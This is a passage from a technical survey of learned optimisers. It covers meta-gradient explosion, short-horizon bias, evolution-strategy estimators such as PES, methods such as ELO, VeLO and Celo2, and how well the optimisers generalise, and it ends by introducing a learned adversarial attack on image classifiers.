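The step size learned in the previous section came from runs of a single step. With longer runs the same calculation goes wrong quickly. On the same quadratic loss $f = \tfrac12 a\theta^2$, where each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\phi a$, a run of $T$ steps from $\theta = 1$ ends with a loss of $\tfrac12 a(1-\phi a)^{2T}$, and the meta-gradient is

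$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\phi} = -a^2\,T\,(1-\phi a)^{2T-1}$$

Suppose $a = 10$ and $T = 20$. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by $-0.5$ when $\phi = 0.15$ and by $-1.5$ when $\phi = 0.25$. The meta-gradient is proportional to the 39th power of this factor, so it is about $4\times10^{-9}$ at $\phi = 0.15$ and about $1.5\times10^{10}$ at $\phi = 0.25$. With the earlier step size of 0.05, one step of gradient descent on $\phi$ would barely change it from 0.15, but would move it from 0.25 to below $-700$ million.

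Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach*, proved the general version for quadratics in any number of dimensions. If $L$ is the largest curvature, the meta-gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of steps when $\phi$ is below $2/L$ (0.2 here) and grows exponentially when $\phi$ is above it. The problem is the size of the gradient rather than bad local minima, since the meta-loss is still strictly convex in $\phi$, with a single minimum.

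Wang and colleagues suggest minimising the logarithm of the final loss, divided by $T$, instead. In the example, its derivative is $-2a/(1-\phi a)$, which is 40 at $\phi = 0.15$ and about 13 at $\phi = 0.25$. But backpropagation computes this derivative as a ratio of two numbers that still explode or vanish. After 100 steps at $\phi = 0.15$, both are below $10^{-55}$, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. Wang and colleagues confirmed that standard software can fail in this way, while a rearranged formula works. However, that formula requires the curvatures, which nobody knows for a neural network.

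### The same product in real networks

For gradient descent on any smooth loss, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, give the meta-gradient as

$$\frac{d f(\theta_T)}{d\phi} = -\,g_T^{\top}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\left(I - \phi H_j\right)\right) g_i$$

Here $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at step $j$. The factor $I - \phi H_j$ is the Jacobian of one update: it gives the effect of a small shift in $\theta$ before the step on $\theta$ after it. On the quadratic every factor is $1-\phi a$, and the formula reduces to the one above. A learned optimiser has a more complicated Jacobian, which also covers its hidden state, but the product has the same form. If the Jacobian stays constant, as *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) explains, the gradient grows or shrinks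 exponentially with the number of steps, and if the Jacobian stretches some directions the run may even become chaotic. (The 2016 shortcut of dropping second derivatives replaces every $I - \phi H_j$ with $I$. That removes this source of explosion, at the price of the errors described earlier.)

A loss can also stay moderate while its slope with respect to $\phi$ becomes very large. Metz and colleagues ran gradient descent with momentum on $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, a curve with two valleys, starting from $w = -1.2$. With low momentum, the run settles in the first valley, at $w = 0$. With more, it reaches the deeper valley near 3.5, and with more still, it swings between the two before settling in either. After many steps, the final loss plotted against momentum is nearly flat except for almost vertical jumps where the run switches valleys. They saw similar behaviour when training a small network with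 Adam for 40 steps, where learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 produced drastically different networks even with all randomness held fixed.

### Short-horizon bias

Truncated unrolling trains the optimiser on short stretches of a run, partly because this keeps the product of Jacobians short. But it favours update rules that do well over the next few steps, and these can differ a lot from the rules that give a good result at the end of the run.

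In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) found that on quadratics the bias needs both noisy gradients and unequal curvatures, so the noiseless one-dimensional quadratic can't show it. Suppose instead that a quadratic has two directions. The steep one has curvature 1, and each gradient points to a noisy estimate of the minimum with variance 1. The shallow one has curvature 0.01 and no noise, and starts 10 away from the minimum. With a step size of 1, each step moves the steep coordinate to the latest noisy estimate, so its expected loss stays at 0.5. The shallow loss also starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.01 in the first step.

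With half the step size, one step reduces the steep loss from 0.5 to 0.25, because the update averages two noisy positions, but reduces the shallow loss by only 0.005. Anyone looking only one step ahead would choose this smaller step, then a step size of about a third next time. Over a longer run, shrinking the steps this early gives a worse result. Two hundred steps of size 1 would reduce the shallow loss to about 0.009, and a few small steps at the end could then reduce the noise in the steep direction.

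Wu and colleagues compared learning-rate and momentum schedules on a 1,000-dimensional noisy quadratic over 250 steps. The schedule that always minimised the next loss finished with a loss of 63.86, the best constant learning rate and momentum with 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the final loss with 4.25. They then fitted learning-rate schedules for a small MNIST network, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the schedule fitted to 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule fitted to all 20,000. A meta-training horizon of 100 steps was typical at the time.

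Metz and colleagues found the same bias when they learned Adam's learning rate in runs of 10,000 steps. The learning rate started near its best value, but severe truncation drove it down and made the results worse. The sum of the truncated meta-gradients over the run was anti-correlated with the true meta-gradient.

This bias should be smaller for attacks than for network training. The gradient of a fixed classifier at a given image has no sampling noise unless the defence adds some, and a run of 20 or 100 steps may be short enough to unroll in full. Explosion is still possible, since 20 steps were enough to cause it on the quadratic. The projection does stop the perturbation itself from diverging.

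### Smoothing the meta-loss

A staircase becomes a slope if one blurs it. Metz and colleagues replaced the meta-loss at $\phi$ with its average over random values near $\phi$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient of this average without any backpropagation. They draw a random perturbation $\epsilon$ of the optimiser's parameters, run the optimiser with $\phi+\epsilon$ and with $\phi-\epsilon$, and average

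$$\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\left[\mathcal{L}(\phi+\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(\phi-\epsilon)\right]$$

over many draws. (This $\epsilon$ has nothing to do with the limit on pixel changes in an attack.) The estimate depends on how much the loss differs between the two runs, however steep the cliff between them. Smoothing therefore suits the case of the two valleys. It would not rescue the quadratic at $\phi = 0.25$, where the loss itself is about $5.5\times10^7$.

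The price is noise, since each pair of runs gives information about only one random direction. Metz and colleagues therefore also backpropagated through the perturbed runs, which gives a second estimate of the same smoothed gradient, and weighted the two by the inverse of their variances:

$$g = \frac{g_{\text{bp}}/\sigma_{\text{bp}}^{2} + g_{\text{es}}/\sigma_{\text{es}}^{2}}{1/\sigma_{\text{bp}}^{2} + 1/\sigma_{\text{es}}^{2}}$$

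Early in meta-training, the backpropagated gradient estimate had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than that of the evolution strategies estimate, but by the end its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. Giving more weight to the estimate with lower variance lets meta-training use whichever is better at the time.

They used this estimator to train a coordinate-wise network of about 1,000 parameters to optimise convolutional networks with 20,000 weights, lengthening each stretch from 50 to 10,000 steps during meta-training. On most of 100 test tasks from the same family, the learned optimiser beat a version of Adam with eight settings tuned over more than 2,000 combinations. It also reduced the training loss faster in wall-clock time. Removing either half of the estimator made results worse, as did fixing the stretch at 10 or 100 steps. But each sample requires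 two forward and two backward passes through the unrolled run, meta-training took 128 processors in parallel, and the quality of the result still varied with the random starting values of $\phi$.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies still give biased gradient estimates if each estimate covers only a short stretch of training. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021) removed this bias in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* with a small change, which was to weight each loss by the sum of all perturbations so far instead of only the current one.

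The method (PES) keeps $N$ copies of the inner problem running, called particles. For each new stretch $k$, particle $i$ draws a fresh perturbation $\epsilon_k^{(i)}$ of the optimiser's parameters, continues from where it stopped, and records its loss $L_k^{(i)}$. It also keeps the sum of every perturbation it has received since its run began. The estimator multiplies the loss by that sum:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\xi_k^{(i)}\,L_k^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \epsilon_1^{(i)} + \dots + \epsilon_k^{(i)}$$

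Ordinary truncated evolution strategies use $\epsilon_k$ in place of $\xi_k$ and start all particles from the same unperturbed state. For example, suppose the loss in the second stretch is $3\phi_1 - \phi_2$, where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the optimiser's parameter as used in the first and second stretches. Both are the same number, so the true derivative is $3 - 1 = 2$. The truncated method perturbs only $\phi_2$, so its estimate is $-1$, which has the wrong sign. PES averages $(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)(3\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)/\sigma^2$. The cross terms average to zero, leaving 2.

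PES takes the same computation per update as truncated evolution strategies. It also stores one accumulated perturbation per particle, which adds at most 5% to memory for a 1,000-parameter optimiser training 20,000 weights. Noise is the larger problem. When Vicol and colleagues cut a fixed sequence into more and more stretches, the variance fell at first and then rose linearly. Adding the backpropagated gradient of the latest stretch cut the variance by a factor of 10 to 100, but this works only if the loss is differentiable. The proof that PES is unbiased also assumes that $\phi$ stays fixed throughout a run. In practice, $\phi$ changes after every stretch, and each particle carries a state produced by older values. Small meta-training steps limit the resulting error.

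Vicol and colleagues tested persistent evolution strategies (PES) on a learned optimiser, splitting runs of 1,000 steps into stretches of only four. PES reached lower losses than truncated evolution strategies and varied less between random starts. The test compares the two estimators cleanly, but it covers only one task, training a small CIFAR-10 network, and includes no hand-designed optimisers as baselines.

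### Curriculum and imitation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, kept the meta-gradient unchanged but trained the optimiser on progressively longer runs. Their curriculum starts with runs of 100 steps and moves on to 200, 500, 1,000 and so on. At each stage they validate on the next length up, stopping when longer runs no longer improve the validation loss. This avoids long runs with an untrained optimiser, which would be chaotic.

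They combined this with imitation. In about 30% of meta-training rounds, a hand-designed optimiser (Adam, SGD or Adagrad) performs the run, and the learned optimiser trains to match its updates by minimising the squared difference. This gives a stable training signal even when the learned optimiser's own runs are useless.

Chen and colleagues applied both techniques, a curriculum and imitation, to the 2016 LSTM, meta-training it on one small MNIST network and testing it for 10,000 steps on five problems. Without them, the LSTM was unstable over runs that long, even on the network used for meta-training. Meta-training it for more rounds on short runs tended to make its long runs worse. With both techniques, the LSTM reached lower training losses than several newer, more elaborate learned optimisers. The curriculum helped more on fully connected networks and imitation more on convolutional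 ones, which suggests that imitation mainly prevents the learned rule from fitting one architecture too closely.

The curriculum also saved computation. It took 540,000 inner steps, about a ninth of the 5 million that the best version without it had needed. (The paper claims less than a fourteenth, because it adds up the stages incorrectly.)

### ELO: spending computation on the late steps

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, combine these ideas in a method called ELO. They observe that recent meta-training spends most of its computation on early steps, which the optimiser soon learns to handle, while the failures happen later. Recent meta-training starts every run from random weights and typically draws the run's length log-uniformly, for example between 100 and 2,000 steps. With that range, half the runs end before step 450.

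After each run, ELO finds the step with the lowest loss, just before the run stalled or diverged, and stores the complete state from that step, including the accumulated PES perturbations. The next run resumes from the stored state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. Each run still adds at most 2,000 steps, but a chain of resumed runs can go further. In tests with different probabilities of resuming, the furthest step reached rose from 5,153 at a probability of 0.1 to 91,221 at 0.9. Huang and colleagues argue that the PES estimates remain unbiased because the stored state is complete. Their short proof does not address how ELO picks that state, which it does by low loss, and the loss depends on the perturbations.

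On its own, the buffer made meta-training unstable, because a poor optimiser kept resuming in the regions where it failed. So ELO adds an expert, a hand-designed optimiser that computes its own update $u^E$ alongside the learned update $u^\phi$. The inner problem follows a mixture:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\rho)\,u_t^{E} + \rho\,u_t^{\phi}$$

The weight $\rho$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 over meta-training, so the expert does all the driving at first and none at the end. The meta-loss shifts in step with it:

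$$(1-\rho)\left[0.7\left(1 - \cos(u_t^{E}, u_t^{\phi})\right) + 0.3\,\Big|\,\|u_t^{E}\| - \|u_t^{\phi}\|\,\Big|\right] + \rho\, f(\theta_t)$$

The first term in the bracket penalises differences in direction, and the second penalises differences in length. Treating them separately worked better than the usual squared error, and direction needed more weight. By the end, only the task loss $f$ counts, so the learned optimiser can surpass its teacher.

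Huang and colleagues meta-trained on four classification tasks with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, using a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. They applied ELO to a small coordinate-wise network and to Celo2, a recent learned optimiser that also processes whole weight matrices. Then they trained two standard large image classifiers on ImageNet, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
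|---|---|---|
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Coordinate-wise network | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Coordinate-wise network, curriculum and imitation | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| Coordinate-wise network, ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

ELO greatly improved the weaker optimiser but improved the stronger one by only about half a point or less. In an ablation on a small language model, expert supervision alone brought a substantial improvement, and the buffer added a further gain that grew later in training.

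On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon, a hand-designed optimiser that evens out the update to each weight matrix so that no direction dominates. These wins are not fully independent evidence, because Huang and colleagues had used the smaller model's results to choose the expert and the larger model's to choose the resume probability. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was ahead again.

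One meta-training run with ELO took 4 hours 23 minutes on a single H100 GPU for the coordinate-wise network and 6 hours 25 minutes for Celo2. These runs took 36% and 24% longer, respectively, than the same number of meta-training updates without ELO, mostly because of extra data movement, which should matter less on larger tasks. The headline figure of under 7 GPU-hours covers a single run and excludes the earlier searches over meta-learning rates, resume probabilities and imitation weights.

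## When does a learned update rule work on new tasks?

Larger learned optimisers do well on tasks that resemble their meta-training tasks but can fail badly on others, just as the step size in the toy example diverged on a much steeper bowl. Researchers call an optimiser's performance on unfamiliar tasks its meta-generalisation.

A new task can differ from the meta-training tasks in at least four ways, and success with one kind of change is weak evidence of success with the others. New data are usually the mildest change, since the gradients will have roughly familiar sizes. A longer run takes the optimiser into a stage, such as the slow final approach to a minimum, that meta-training may never have reached. In a larger model, more parameters move at once, so updates that are reasonable for each parameter can add up to too large a step. A different architecture or loss can change both the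 sizes of the gradients and the shape of the loss. In an attack, the corresponding changes are a new image, more attack steps, a higher resolution, and a different classifier or attack loss.

### Altered networks in 2016

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried their MNIST optimiser on altered networks without further meta-training. It still outperformed the hand-designed optimisers when they doubled the number of hidden units to 40 and when they added a second hidden layer. It failed when they replaced the network's sigmoid units, which output values between 0 and 1, with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

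"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" reports that an optimiser meta-trained on a sigmoid network failed on a ReLU network, and explains this only by saying that ReLU units change the dynamics of training too much. Gradient sizes probably play a part. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient at each hidden unit by the slope of its activation function, which is at most 0.25 for a sigmoid and either 0 or 1 for a ReLU. With the same error signal, switching to ReLU therefore makes some gradients at least four times larger and others exactly zero. A learned optimiser can still work with ReLU units if it is meta-trained on them, as the same study's CIFAR-10 optimiser did.

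The 2016 optimisers had coped with new data, longer runs and larger images. The failure came from changing a single function inside the network.

### Meta-training on toy problems

Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues confirmed the weakness in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017). In their tests on MNIST, an optimiser of the 2016 design, meta-trained on a sigmoid network, worked poorly on a ReLU network and a small convolutional one. They changed both the optimiser and its meta-training tasks.

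"Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize" (2017) describes an optimiser with three levels of recurrent network. A network with 10 units runs on each parameter, one with 20 units runs on each block of parameters, such as a weight matrix, and a single global network coordinates the blocks. This hierarchy lets parameters share information and needs less memory per parameter than the 40 LSTM units used in "Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" (2016).

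They also made the optimiser much less sensitive to scale. Like Adam, it divides averaged gradients by their typical size before the network receives them. The output has a separate direction $d$ and log step length $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta = e^{\eta}\,\frac{d}{\|d\|/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the block. The network only raises or lowers $\eta$ relative to its recent average and never sets it directly. Each meta-training run started from a random step length between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, which was not an input to the network. The network therefore had to infer from the gradients whether its steps were too long or too short, and could not memorise a length that suited the meta-training tasks.

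Wichrowska and colleagues trained their optimiser on standard two-dimensional test functions, quadratic bowls, logistic regression and several problems that allow only slow progress. None of these tasks included a neural network with hidden layers. They added noise to some gradients, set most of the entries to zero in others, and rescaled parameters relative to each other. The meta-loss was the average logarithm of the loss, so reducing a loss from 0.01 to 0.001 counted as much as reducing it from 10 to 1.

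The learned optimiser performed about as well as Adam, RMSprop and SGD with momentum on four new problems, including small convolutional and fully connected networks. Wichrowska and colleagues had picked the best learning rate for each baseline on each problem, from a range between $10^{-9}$ and 0.1. Matching these baselines is impressive for an optimiser that had not been trained on such networks.

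The learned optimiser was then used to train two large image classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, on ImageNet. For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps it kept up with hand-designed optimisers that used published settings for these networks. After that it stopped making progress, and on Inception V3 the loss levelled off at about 6.5, compared with a cross-entropy of 6.9 for a classifier that gives all thousand categories the same probability.

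The toy tasks probably explain the stall. Wichrowska and colleagues noticed that the optimiser often solved them almost exactly early in a run, so it learned little from the later steps. To fix this, they added small random changes to the parameters at every step, which keeps the optimiser from reaching the minimum. The Inception V3 run already used this fix and still stalled. Their optimiser therefore worked on new architectures and much larger models, but not over long runs. It was also considerably slower per step than Adam on small batches.

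### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to build a general-purpose optimiser by meta-training on a far larger scale. They used about 4,000 TPU-months, running between 1,000 and 4,000 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) for roughly four weeks.

In VeLO, an LSTM with 512 units processes each weight matrix as a whole, using summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. It sets the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units each, which computes the update for each parameter. The LSTM therefore runs once per matrix instead of once per parameter.

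The meta-training tasks came from a generator that combined different datasets, sizes, activation functions and types of model, from simple image classifiers to Transformers (the architecture behind language models). Random modifications, such as rescaling the weights or lowering the numerical precision, added more variety. Metz and colleagues estimated meta-gradients with evolution strategies on complete runs and used the final loss as the meta-loss. This avoids the bias of truncated runs but requires a lot of computation.

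Metz and colleagues' main benchmark has 83 small tasks, similar to those used in meta-training. They estimated how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would need to match the loss VeLO reached after 10,000 steps. Adam needed more than 10,000 steps on every task, more than 40,000 on about half of them, and more than 160,000 on over 14%. Comparing step counts can make a small difference in quality look large, because late in training a slight gap in loss may take many steps to close. They also compared VeLO with a tougher baseline, NAdamW, a variant of Adam with Nesterov momentum and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. They tried 1,000 settings of NAdamW per task, including learning-rate schedules, and a single run of VeLO still beat the best of them on more than 85% of the tasks.

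Results on larger tasks were more mixed. VeLO matched or beat Adam tuned over 20 settings on five of six workloads from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. It performed about as well as NAdamW on two types of model that were absent from meta-training. But it did worse than a heavily tuned Adam on image classifiers with about 300 million and 650 million parameters. On a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged until Metz and colleagues added weight decay, whose strength the user has to choose. On a model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimiser after the same number of steps, although each of VeLO's steps used four times as much data.

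Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit at about 500 million parameters (later work on Celo2 gives 600 million) and point out that few meta-training tasks were even 5% of that size. The loss also jumped immediately when VeLO took over a network that another optimiser had partly trained, because every meta-training run had started from random weights. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to walk learned only to stand still.

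### The independent test of VeLO

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: classifying photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting clicks on advertisements, and predicting properties of molecules. They ran every baseline at default settings, with a learning-rate schedule for the three Adam variants. Each optimiser had one time limit for reaching a target on the training data and another for reaching a target on held-out validation data. Scores range from 0, for an optimiser that is never fast enough to count, to 1, for one that is fastest on every workload.

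| Optimiser | Training target | Validation target |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| SGD with momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, prompted with 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adam reached all four training targets and VeLO only one, even though VeLO was meta-trained for low training loss and nobody had tuned Adam for these workloads. On validation data, VeLO reached three targets and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains much of this reversal, since an optimiser that fits the training data less closely can do better on new data. On ImageNet, VeLO finished with more than twice Adam's training loss (0.105 against 0.047) but the lowest validation loss of any optimiser.

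They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user must specify the number of training steps in advance. When given the full number of steps, VeLO reached the training target on the molecule task but missed it on the click task. When given 75% of that number, it reached the target on the click task but missed it on the molecule task.

Four workloads are a small sample, and VeLO's validation scores are better than the paper's sceptical conclusion suggests. But users can also limit overfitting by stopping Adam early, so those scores are poor evidence that VeLO optimises better. An attacker wants the highest loss on a given input and has no validation set, so the training scores are the relevant ones.

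### Why wider networks need smaller steps

Learned update rules can fail on larger models partly because the same change to each weight has a larger total effect in a wider layer. In a unit that computes $z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, where each input $x_i$ has a size of about 1, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is proportional to $x_i$. A step like Adam's changes each weight by about $\eta$, and these changes all push $z$ in the same direction, so $z$ moves by about $\eta n$. With $\eta = 0.001$, that is about 0.13 in a layer with 128 inputs and about 8 in a layer with 8,192. An optimiser meta-trained on narrow networks can therefore take steps that are far too large in wide ones.

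Maximal-update parameterisation (μP) removes this dependence on width. It sets the size of the initial weights, a multiplier on the output layer and the step size in each layer as functions of the width. In the example, it divides the step by $n$, so $z$ moves by about $\eta$ at any width. It is called "maximal" because it makes the updates in every layer as large as possible without their effects growing as the network gets wider.

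In *μLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) derived these factors for learned optimisers. The learned network still proposes each update, and a hand-derived factor rescales it. On networks wider than those used in meta-training, the resulting optimisers did better than ones of the same design meta-trained without μP. This comparison isolates the effect of μP but does not test whether a learned rule is better than a well-tuned Adam. The researchers also reported gains on deeper networks and longer runs, although these gains do not follow from the argument about width.

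Huang and colleagues, whose ELO optimisers carried over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones, suggest adding μP to their method.

### Celo2: learning the direction only

After VeLO, researchers tried to meta-train general-purpose optimisers with less compute. The optimiser in *Celo* (2025) kept VeLO's small per-parameter network and took only 24 GPU-hours to meta-train, but it failed on large tasks. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) attribute this failure to Celo's learned step-size schedule. Their new optimiser learns only the update rule, and the user sets the step size.

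The Celo2 network has two hidden layers of eight units and runs separately on each parameter. Its inputs are the parameter, its gradient, three running averages of the gradient with different decay factors, one of the squared gradient, and features based on averages over the rows and columns of the weight matrix. The rule divides each input by its root mean square (RMS) over the matrix, then does the same with the output $u$:

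$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{u_t}{\mathrm{rms}(u_t)} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The user chooses the step size $\eta$ and the weight decay $\lambda$. Doubling every entry of $u$ leaves the update unchanged.

Much of Celo2 remains hand-designed. It orthogonalises the update (evens it out), as Muon does, before dividing by the RMS. Adam handles biases and embeddings (the vectors that represent words). In most experiments the step size follows a standard schedule, rising at first and then falling along a cosine curve.

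Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the network with PES on four tasks, using runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. In each task, a small fully connected network classifies 8×8-pixel images. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 2.9 million chip-hours for VeLO. The 4.5 GPU-hours cover a single meta-training run and exclude the experiments that led to the design.

Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the largest about a million times the size of the meta-training networks. Training was stable at all three sizes, and they report that Celo2 outperformed AdamW and VeLO. They tried seven step sizes and three strengths of weight decay for Celo2. For AdamW, they started from settings found in earlier, larger searches (13 learning rates for the smallest model, for example) and then tuned its weight decay too.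 VeLO ran in its self-tuning mode. The comparison with AdamW is therefore reasonably fair, although the largest model was trained on only half the usual amount of data for its size.

Comparing Celo2 with Muon shows more clearly what the learned part contributes. On the 124-million-parameter model, the better of two versions of Celo2 practically tied with Muon, with a final loss of 3.3559 against 3.3564. The only difference between the two optimisers is that this version of Celo2 orthogonalises a learned update instead of ordinary momentum. Much of Celo2's lead over AdamW may therefore come from orthogonalisation. In the ELO experiments, Muon outperformed even the improved Celo2 at 1.3 billion parameters.

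The best step size also did not carry over between models. It fell from 0.000464 for the smallest language model to 0.00002 for the largest, a factor of 23, while the width grew by a factor of about five. μP aims to avoid this sort of retuning, though the change in width does not account for the whole drop.

Celo2 also worked on long runs and unfamiliar losses. It trained an ImageNet classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also beat AdamW, for which Moudgil and colleagues had searched the same range of learning rates. On three Atari games, it performed about as well as a well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at much lower scores. Orthogonalisation makes Celo2 take about 1.3 times as long as Adam, but without it the two take the same time.

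### From 160 steps to 100,000

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, stretched the run length much further. They meta-trained on runs of 160 steps and tested on a run of 100,000, which is 625 times as long. Their optimiser can only mix gradients from the current run:

$$\Delta\theta = -s\left(a_1S_1 + a_2S_2 + \dots + a_HS_H\right)$$

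$S_1$ is the latest gradient, $S_2$ averages up to two gradients before it, $S_3$ up to four before those, and so on. Each average can cover twice as many steps as the one before, so 17 of them are enough for 131,071 steps. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a network with 37,389 weights of its own sets the coefficients $a_h$, which are never negative and add up to 1, and an overall gain $s$ between 0 and 2. The averaging scheme, the grouping and these limits are hand-designed.

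Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks, each with fewer than 10,000 parameters. It used six averages covering 63 steps. For longer runs, Choi and colleagues added more averages without retraining the network.

The 100,000-step test used BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model that learns to fill in missing words. Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer, and the learned rule updated the rest. This mixed arrangement finished with a validation loss of 3.46, compared with 3.81 for Adam alone. When the learned rule updated everything, it reached 3.89, compared with 3.82 for Adam. GPT-Tiny, a similar model that predicts the next word, showed the same pattern over 50,000 steps, with losses of 4.25 for the mixed arrangement, 4.27 for Adam and 4.30 for the learned rule alone. The learned rule stayed stable for far longer than its meta-training runs, but it beat Adam on language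 models only when Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer.

Choi and colleagues used deliberately weak baselines to imitate use without tuning, giving Adam a learning rate of 0.001 and SGD one of 0.01 on every task. With momentum of 0.9, SGD's steps were about 0.1 times the average recent gradient, whereas the learned gain $s$ was 1 at the start of meta-training. A tuned momentum baseline would help to show whether the improvement comes from well-chosen coefficients or just from larger steps.

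On a CIFAR-100 image classifier, the ranking depended on when accuracy was measured. At the end of training, the learned rule had reached 31.7%, compared with 31.2% for SGD with momentum and 28.0% for Adam. At each run's lowest validation loss, SGD with momentum was ahead, at 32.5% compared with 31.1% for the learned rule. The learned rule had a larger lead on nine small graph problems, where it averaged 76.5% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for Adam and 73.0% for SGD with momentum.

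Because of its long memory, the optimiser also stored more data than Adam: 301 MB compared with 35 MB for BERT-Tiny. On GPT-Tiny, each training step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam.

### Scale, variety and guarantees

A rule that normalises its updates cannot diverge just because the gradients are larger than in meta-training. In the toy example, a step of fixed length towards the minimum would be the same for every curvature. But near the minimum, steps of fixed length keep jumping back and forth across it, so a normalised rule still needs a step-size schedule to shorten them.

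Learned step-length schedules have been harder to transfer to new tasks than learned update directions. Wichrowska and colleagues let the network adjust the step length, and progress stalled on ImageNet. VeLO learned a schedule that depends on the user's estimate of the run length, and Celo's learned schedule did not carry over to large models. Celo2 scaled to larger models than the other three, using a hand-designed schedule.

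Moudgil and colleagues measured how much normalisation and variety each contribute by testing a simplified Celo2, without orthogonalisation or Adam, on the 30-million-parameter language model. The final loss was 3.96 with raw outputs and 3.81 with normalised ones. Normalising only after meta-training did not help (3.99), so the network has to be meta-trained with normalisation.

Variety during meta-training made a larger difference. Moudgil and colleagues multiplied each network's initial parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which changes the sizes of the gradients. Without this step, the loss rose from 3.81 to 4.42. A rule tuned to one step length does badly when the scale of the problem changes, so random rescaling favours rules that respond to relative sizes. These figures come from the task on which they also chose several details of the design, so the effects may differ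 in size on other tasks.

VeLO's meta-training had far more variety than Celo2's, including random rescaling, but VeLO still failed on the largest models. Variety helps mainly with the properties that vary during meta-training. When a property of a new task lies far outside the range seen in meta-training, as model size did for VeLO, building the right behaviour into the update rule may work better than adding more training tasks.

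None of these optimisers has been proven to reduce the loss on a new task. Adam hasn't either, but it has a far longer record of use. The evidence for a learned rule comes from tests, and a good result may not hold even slightly outside the tested conditions. On a network that predicts properties of crystals, VeLO reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than a hand-tuned baseline did in 184,000, and it kept its advantage in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline, and its own results got worse.

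## How does a learned optimiser attack a model whose gradients it can see?

The Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces PGD's sign step with a small LSTM and keeps the gradient calculation and the projection. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) had used a recurrent network to compute perturbations in order to train more robust classifiers. Yang and colleagues wanted a stronger test for classifiers that others had already trained.

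### The learned step

Write $\nabla_t$ for the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the image at step $t$. The learned attack then takes the step

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\, u_t\right), \qquad (u_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi(\nabla_t,\, h_t)$$

PGD is the special case $u_t = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_t)$. The LSTM $m_\phi$ has two layers and, like the 2016 optimiser, works coordinate-wise, so an attack on one CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 separate states $h$.

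The LSTM's move, unlike PGD's, can depend on the size of the gradient and on earlier steps. Here is one step on two pixels, with changes measured in units of 1/255, a limit $\epsilon$ of 8 and a step size $\alpha$ of 2. The learned rule's outputs are invented for illustration.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Change so far | +7 | −3 |
| Current gradient | 0.004 | −0.00002 |
| PGD's output | +1 | −1 |
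| Change after PGD's step | +8 (clipped from +9) | −5 |
| Learned output (invented) | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Change after the learned step | +8 (clipped from +8.8) | −3.4 |

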